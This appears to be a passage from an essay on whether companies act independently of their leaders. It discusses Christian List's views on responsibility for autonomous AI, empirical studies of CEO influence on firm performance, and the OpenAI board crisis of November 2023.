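List's 2021 article applies this work to AI, but the theorem doesn't carry over. A board's judgments depend entirely on its members' judgments and its rules, so List needed a proof that the board's judgments could still differ from its members'. An AI system's judgments aren't made up of anyone's votes. Its designers and operators influence it as parents influence a child, and parents aren't normally responsible for what their adult children do. List infers that AI systems could become more independent of people than companies are.

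He thinks an agent can bear responsibility only if it can judge right and wrong and act on that judgment, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. He thinks some companies qualify, because they have procedures such as ethics committees for questioning their own conduct. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it also qualifies or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, calls the demand for moral AI too onerous, since it is technically hard to meet and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

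Other writers think the corporate precedent is misleading. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that a company's decisions can be traced to human agents and shareholders, whereas even an AI system's creators may not understand its actions. The difference is real but smaller than it sounds, since investigators couldn't trace the ferry disaster to anyone senior enough for the company to be convicted.

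List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that an agent controls an action if its own beliefs and goals make the difference to whether the action happens. One could study companies in a similar way, by asking whether a company would have done the same thing with somebody else in charge.

### How much leaders matter

The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor made the first well-known attempt to measure this in 1972. They studied 167 large American companies in 13 industries from 1946 to 1965 and estimated how much of the variation in their results was associated with the year, the industry, the company, and changes of president or chairman. Leadership accounted for 6.5 percent of the variation in sales. For profit margins it accounted for 14.5 percent, compared with 28.5 percent for the industry and 22.7 percent for the company. When they allowed three years for a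 new leader's decisions to take effect, leadership's share of the variation in margins rose to about 32 percent.

People often overstate this study by citing it as proof that leaders hardly matter. The method attributed to leaders only the variation that the year, the industry and the company did not explain. If one founder ran a company for all twenty years, everything he did counted as an effect of the company. Sales also vary so much between large and small companies that even a leader who increased sales by a fifth would explain little of the total variation.

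Chance can make chief executives seem to matter more than they do. If five rolls of a die are credited to one chief executive and the next five to another, one of them will usually look better. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that such luck explained most of what earlier studies had credited to chief executives, and estimated that they accounted for only about 4 to 5 percent of the variation in company performance. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that a better statistical method still gave a much larger figure.

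The economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar (2003) separated the effects of managers from those of companies by following about 500 executives who had each worked for at least three years at each of two or more large American firms. If a manager borrowed heavily or bought many rivals at both firms, the manager was probably the reason. Their statistical model explained 72 percent of the variation in return on assets without information about who the managers were, and 77 percent with it. For the number of acquisitions, the share explained rose from 25 to 36 percent.

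But boards don't choose managers at random. A board that already wants to expand may hire a manager known for buying companies, who then gets credit for the board's plan. In 2013 Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied companies whose chief executives had left for reasons the board hadn't planned, such as death or ill health. They found no unusually large changes in company policy afterwards. This is the best evidence against the idea that managers bring a personal style to the job, and it fits the view that an organization continues in much the same direction when its chief executive changes.

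Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon (2020) avoided the problem of hiring by using records of nearly 13,000 Danish companies to compare a firm's results when its chief executive was in hospital with its results at other times. Profitability and investment both fell while the chief executive was away. For the longest stays, return on assets fell by around one percentage point. The effect was larger in growing firms and family firms. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect.

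These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Lieberson and O'Connor measured how much leaders account for the differences among giant companies. Bertrand and Schoar measured how much managers' habits carry over when they move to a new firm. The Danish study measured what a firm loses when nobody fully replaces its boss for a while, mostly in small and medium-sized firms, where one person does more of the work. So a company can suffer badly without a chief executive and still act much the same under any competent one.

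None of these studies measured whether the company's aims came from its leader. If profits fall while the leader is in hospital, he was good at making profits, but he may have pursued them because the owners and lenders required it and his bonus depended on it. Without him, the company may pursue the same aims less effectively.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the AI company OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Unusually, the board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business, and its legal duty was to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity, not to make money for investors.

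Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal a few days earlier. By 22 November the board had agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept his seat.

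Someone who believes that organizations act independently of the people in them can point out that those with the legal power to change OpenAI's direction tried to do so and failed within five days. The company needed Microsoft's money and computers, and its employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued it at $86 billion. Those pressures favoured the same course whoever sat on the board. OpenAI returned to its earlier state after a large disturbance, as a room with a thermostat does, and even a director who had helped cause the disturbance helped reverse it.

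Krugman's side can explain these events by the actions of particular people. Altman had won his employees' loyalty, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella made a clever offer, and several hundred people protected their own money and the colleagues they trusted. If OpenAI had been a machine with replaceable parts, it should have carried on under either of the two interim chief executives the board appointed, as Bismarck's ministries carried on without him. Instead, almost the whole staff was ready to leave over one man. If they had left, OpenAI would have survived as a legal person with very few people in it, and most of what made it powerful would have moved to Microsoft.

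The first reading better explains why a board with a duty to humanity found it so hard to act against the company's commercial interests, while the second better explains why the staff rallied to Altman in particular. To decide between them, one would need to know what the staff would have done if the board had replaced Altman with someone equally popular who planned to slow the company down. If they had still revolted, that would show that money and the company's momentum mattered more than Altman himself.

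### Findings that would favour either side

The claim that organizations act independently would be stronger if unplanned changes of leader usually didn't change a company's aims, even when the new leader openly wanted different ones. It would be stronger still if companies regularly did things that their managers, owners and staff all opposed, and kept doing them after everyone had noticed. The example of the board that builds an unwanted factory shows that this is possible, but a researcher would have to find many such cases and show that the directors couldn't just change the rule.

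The case that individuals determine a company's conduct would be stronger if, after an unplanned change of leader, its treatment of workers, customers or rivals changed to match what the new leader had said or done before taking over. It would also be stronger if harmful decisions usually enriched the people who made them at the company's expense, as Krugman thought they had at Lehman. Records of private messages and share sales could show this in particular cases.

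A 2022 working paper by Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire comes close to this kind of test. They examined what happened when a chief executive with a business degree took over from one without, including cases where the predecessor had died or retired. Within five years, wages were about 6 percent lower than they would otherwise have been in the United States and 3 percent lower in Denmark. They found no sign that these firms sold or invested more. So who is in charge affects how a company shares its money as well as how much it makes. But the managers shared a type of education rather than a personality, and business schools teach much the same ideas to thousands of people. Krugman could attribute the wage cuts to individual choices, while Stross could answer that those individuals had learned to choose what suited the company.
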